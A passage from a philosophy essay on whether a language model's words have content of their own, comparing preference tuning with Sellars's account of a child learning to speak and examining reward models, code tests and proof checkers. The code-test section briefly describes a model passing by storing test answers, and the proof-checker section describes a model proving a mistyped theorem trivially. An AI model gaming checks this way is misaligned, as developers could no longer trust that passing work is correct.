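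The bank message also fits Koch's theory at least as well as Wheeler's. The history of each copy of the name explains which man it refers to, as with the bank customer called Muhammad. The bank staff's general intentions only help explain why the copying happens.

Wheeler's evidence against Koch includes ChatGPT's answers to questions about how it works. But in the same exchanges, ChatGPT attributed its explanations to public documents rather than to any access to its own workings, so the explanations add little to those documents.

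Wheeler agrees with Koch that history matters. He thinks an exact copy of a model that came into being by accident would not be stating truths, because nobody would have designed it or trained it on human text. On his account, designers help explain why the outputs have content, but the outputs do not need a designer or a reader to keep interpreting them.

### How a child learns to speak

Parents intend their children's words to have certain meanings, and they correct children who use the words wrongly. Nobody concludes from this that the words of a child who has learned to speak have only borrowed meaning. This training, as Sellars (1974) describes it in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, resembles preference tuning in several ways.

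According to Sellars, a child makes noises that sound like words before making noises that are words. We may quote the child at either stage, but early on we do so only "by courtesy and anticipation". The child really says "This is a book" only after getting the hang of how such utterances function in the language.

Sellars says that a child learning to speak acquires "pattern-governed behaviour". The child's responses fit a pattern because training has reinforced those that fit and extinguished those that do not. The child need not intend to produce the pattern, any more than bees intend to produce the patterns of their signals. But parents shape a child's speech on purpose, whereas the bees' signals were shaped by natural selection.

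Some rules describe how things ought to be, for example that children respond to red things with "This is red". A child can conform to this rule without understanding it. Parents who know the rule conclude that they ought to do whatever is likely to make the child conform. They therefore follow a different kind of rule, about what to do, and the child comes to conform as a result.

Sellars thinks every language involves three types of pattern. Speakers respond to things with words, such as saying "Here is a penny" when they see one. They move from some sentences to others, such as from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men". And they move from words to actions, such as raising a hand after thinking "I will now raise my hand". Avoiding certain combinations is even more important, because someone seriously disposed to say "It is raining and it is not raining" would not be using "not"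 with its usual meaning.

A person can make an inference without thinking about a rule. Sellars imagines two people, Jones and Smith. Jones moves directly from the sentence about all men to the one about non-mortals. Smith reasons that anyone entitled to the first sentence is entitled to the second, and then states both. Sellars holds that only Jones is inferring the second sentence from the first, while Smith is reasoning about what he is entitled to say.

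These patterns can give a child's words their meaning before the child can think about the rules. The parents' intentions explain how the child acquired the patterns, but the meaning depends on how the child's own words function. So content can belong to the learner even when a supervisor's intentions shaped the training.

Preference tuning reproduces part of this process. Raters who know the relevant rules choose between responses, and training strengthens one tendency relative to another without requiring the model to intend anything. Models also learn many moves between sentences. But a text-only model responds only to text, so it can respond to the words "a red table" but not to a red table. A model that receives images comes closer to responding to the table itself, and an agent that writes "I will run the tests" and then runs them makes something like the move from words to action.

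The child later learns to think about words as well as things. It can then criticise what other people say, correct itself, train other speakers and propose new standards for using the language. Sellars thinks children acquire these abilities while they are still learning to talk about objects, and learn to recognise a sentence of a certain kind much as they learn to recognise a table.

Models can do some of these things, such as grading other models' responses and finding errors in their own, and developers can use the grades in further training. On Sellars's account, we should not dismiss these abilities just because training produced them, since training produces a child's abilities too. But a child who notices a mistake may speak differently from then on, while a model that corrects itself within an exchange keeps the same parameters unless somebody trains it further. The developers usually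 decide which standards that training will enforce.

This is a good reason to deny that the model is a full member of a linguistic community in Sellars's sense, but a weaker reason to deny that its words have meaning, because the child's words had meaning before the child could train anyone. However, Sellars calls his account "radically oversimplified", and it concerns speakers who also deal with the things they talk about.

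### Rewards without a rater

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological theories must explain original content through functions that come from non-intentional selection. Human feedback doesn't meet this condition, because raters choose deliberately, so it cannot explain how content first arose. It could still explain how a model acquired content in a world where people already had thoughts.

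Replacing the rater with a program does not usually avoid the problem, because the program still reflects some of its makers' purposes. But those purposes need not make the content theirs, just as the content of the rat's neuron did not belong to whoever put out the food.

#### Feedback from another model

In most RLHF, a reward model already stands in for the rater. No person has to read each new response, but the standard still comes from people's judgements.

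Each extra step can weaken the connection to the facts. Suppose raters choose the true sentence in 95 per cent of comparisons, and a reward model matches their choice 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. It then chooses the true sentence with probability

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

If developers train a second judge that matches the first judge 90 per cent of the time in the same way, this figure falls to about 0.79. A state that tracked a judge's predictable errors could then do better than one that tracked the facts, as with raters' errors.

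Developers could give a judging model written principles, such as "prefer the more accurate answer", instead of training it to imitate ratings. The people who wrote the principles would supply the purpose, while the judge's information about Canberra would come mostly from its own training text. If the judge were a copy of the model under training, its verdicts could strengthen a state that already carried information about capitals, but they could not add a new connection to Canberra. If the judge could look up the answer in reliable documents, its verdict would depend on the facts through the people who wrote those documents.

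The content therefore depends, as it does with human raters, on whether the facts affected the verdicts and whether one of the model's states gained influence because it matched those facts. Neither the purpose in the instructions nor the fact that a judge issued a verdict determines the content.

#### Tests of computer code

Automatic tests of code show more clearly how a designer's purpose can differ from what training rewards. Suppose a developer wants a model to write a program that identifies leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 count only if they are divisible by 400. The developer tests the program on 1996, 2004 and 2023.

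| Tests | Result for a program that checks only divisibility by 4 | Result for a program with the full rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1996, 2004 and 2023, with correct answers | Passes | Passes |
| The same years plus 1900, correctly marked as not a leap year | Fails | Passes |
| The same years plus 1900, wrongly marked as a leap year | Passes | Fails |

The developer's purpose is the same in all three rows, but the reward differs. In the first row, the reward cannot favour a state that represents the full rule over one that represents divisibility by 4. In the second, it can favour the full rule. In the third, it favours the simpler rule because the developer made an error.

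The developer in the third row would still be right to call the program with the simpler rule faulty, because the program was meant to identify leap years. That purpose gives it a derived function in Millikan's sense. But the states that helped the model write the program gained influence because they helped it pass the tests, and the calendar's actual rule could affect that selection only as far as the tests reflected it.

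Even the second row does not exclude every alternative, because a program could pass by storing the four test years and their answers, without using any rule. Testing on many years the model had not seen would make this much harder. As with raters who get their evidence in different ways, variety helps because it rules out conditions that would otherwise match the reward just as well.

#### Proof checkers

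A proof checker needs no list of correct answers. Someone states a theorem in a formal language, the model writes a proof, and the checker tests whether every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules. The result does not depend on whether anyone believes the theorem. If a model learns from these results, the facts explain which of its proofs were rewarded, and raters' beliefs are not a rival explanation.

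People still decide what the model should prove, and they can make mistakes when they write it down. To state that there are infinitely many prime numbers, someone might write that for every number n, there is a prime greater than n. If they forgot the words "greater than n", the model could prove the statement by giving the number 2 for every n. The checker would correctly accept this as a proof of the formal sentence, but it would not be a proof of what the person meant.

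A correct formal statement doesn't determine what the symbols refer to either. A checker tests only the form of the proof, so its result would be the same if someone consistently reinterpreted all the names, as in the scheme that swaps Canberra and Sydney. In Sellars's terms, its feedback trains moves from sentence to sentence but not responses to things.

Such training might be enough for words like "and" and "every", if their meaning consists in the inferences they allow. Whether it is enough for the names of numbers depends partly on what numbers are, which philosophers dispute. Such training could not connect "Canberra" with a city, because a checker could confirm that "Canberra has a parliament" follows from certain premises, but could not determine whether the premises are true or which city they are about.

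### Does anyone have to interpret the result?

Whoever or whatever supplies the reward, the resulting content may not depend on a present interpreter. Nobody today can read Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, but its inscriptions presumably kept their meaning after the last reader died.

Ruyant gives readers a larger role in the case of chatbots, treating a conversation with one as a kind of fiction in which the user's imagination is central. The text can still have real effects if people adopt it as their own. This view fits cases where a user treats the chatbot as a character, but it fits less well when no person reads the text. For example, a coding agent may write a note that a test has failed and use it to decide what to change next. The note can guide the agent correctly or incorrectly even if nobody sees it.

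A sceptic can reply that the note is only a step in a mechanical process, like a signal inside a thermostat. But the sceptic would then be denying that the process has any content, rather than claiming that a reader supplies it.

Another variation on the Canberra case separates reading from selection. Suppose everyone began to use "Canberra" as a name for Sydney, but nobody retrained the model. Readers would misunderstand its old answers if they gave the word its new meaning. The model's states would still have the same training history. If developers then trained the model on the new usage, some of those states could acquire new functions.

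The two-bitser is a difficulty for this division because its content changed in Panama without any physical change. A company might likewise choose an existing model because its answers happened to suit people with the new usage. Dennett could say this choice gave the model's states new content. On Dretske's view, the company would only have assigned the model a function that depends on the company's purposes, and the functions its states had already acquired through learning would not depend on those purposes. On this view, the model could therefore have content of its own and still serve as a tool whose users give its outputs another meaning.
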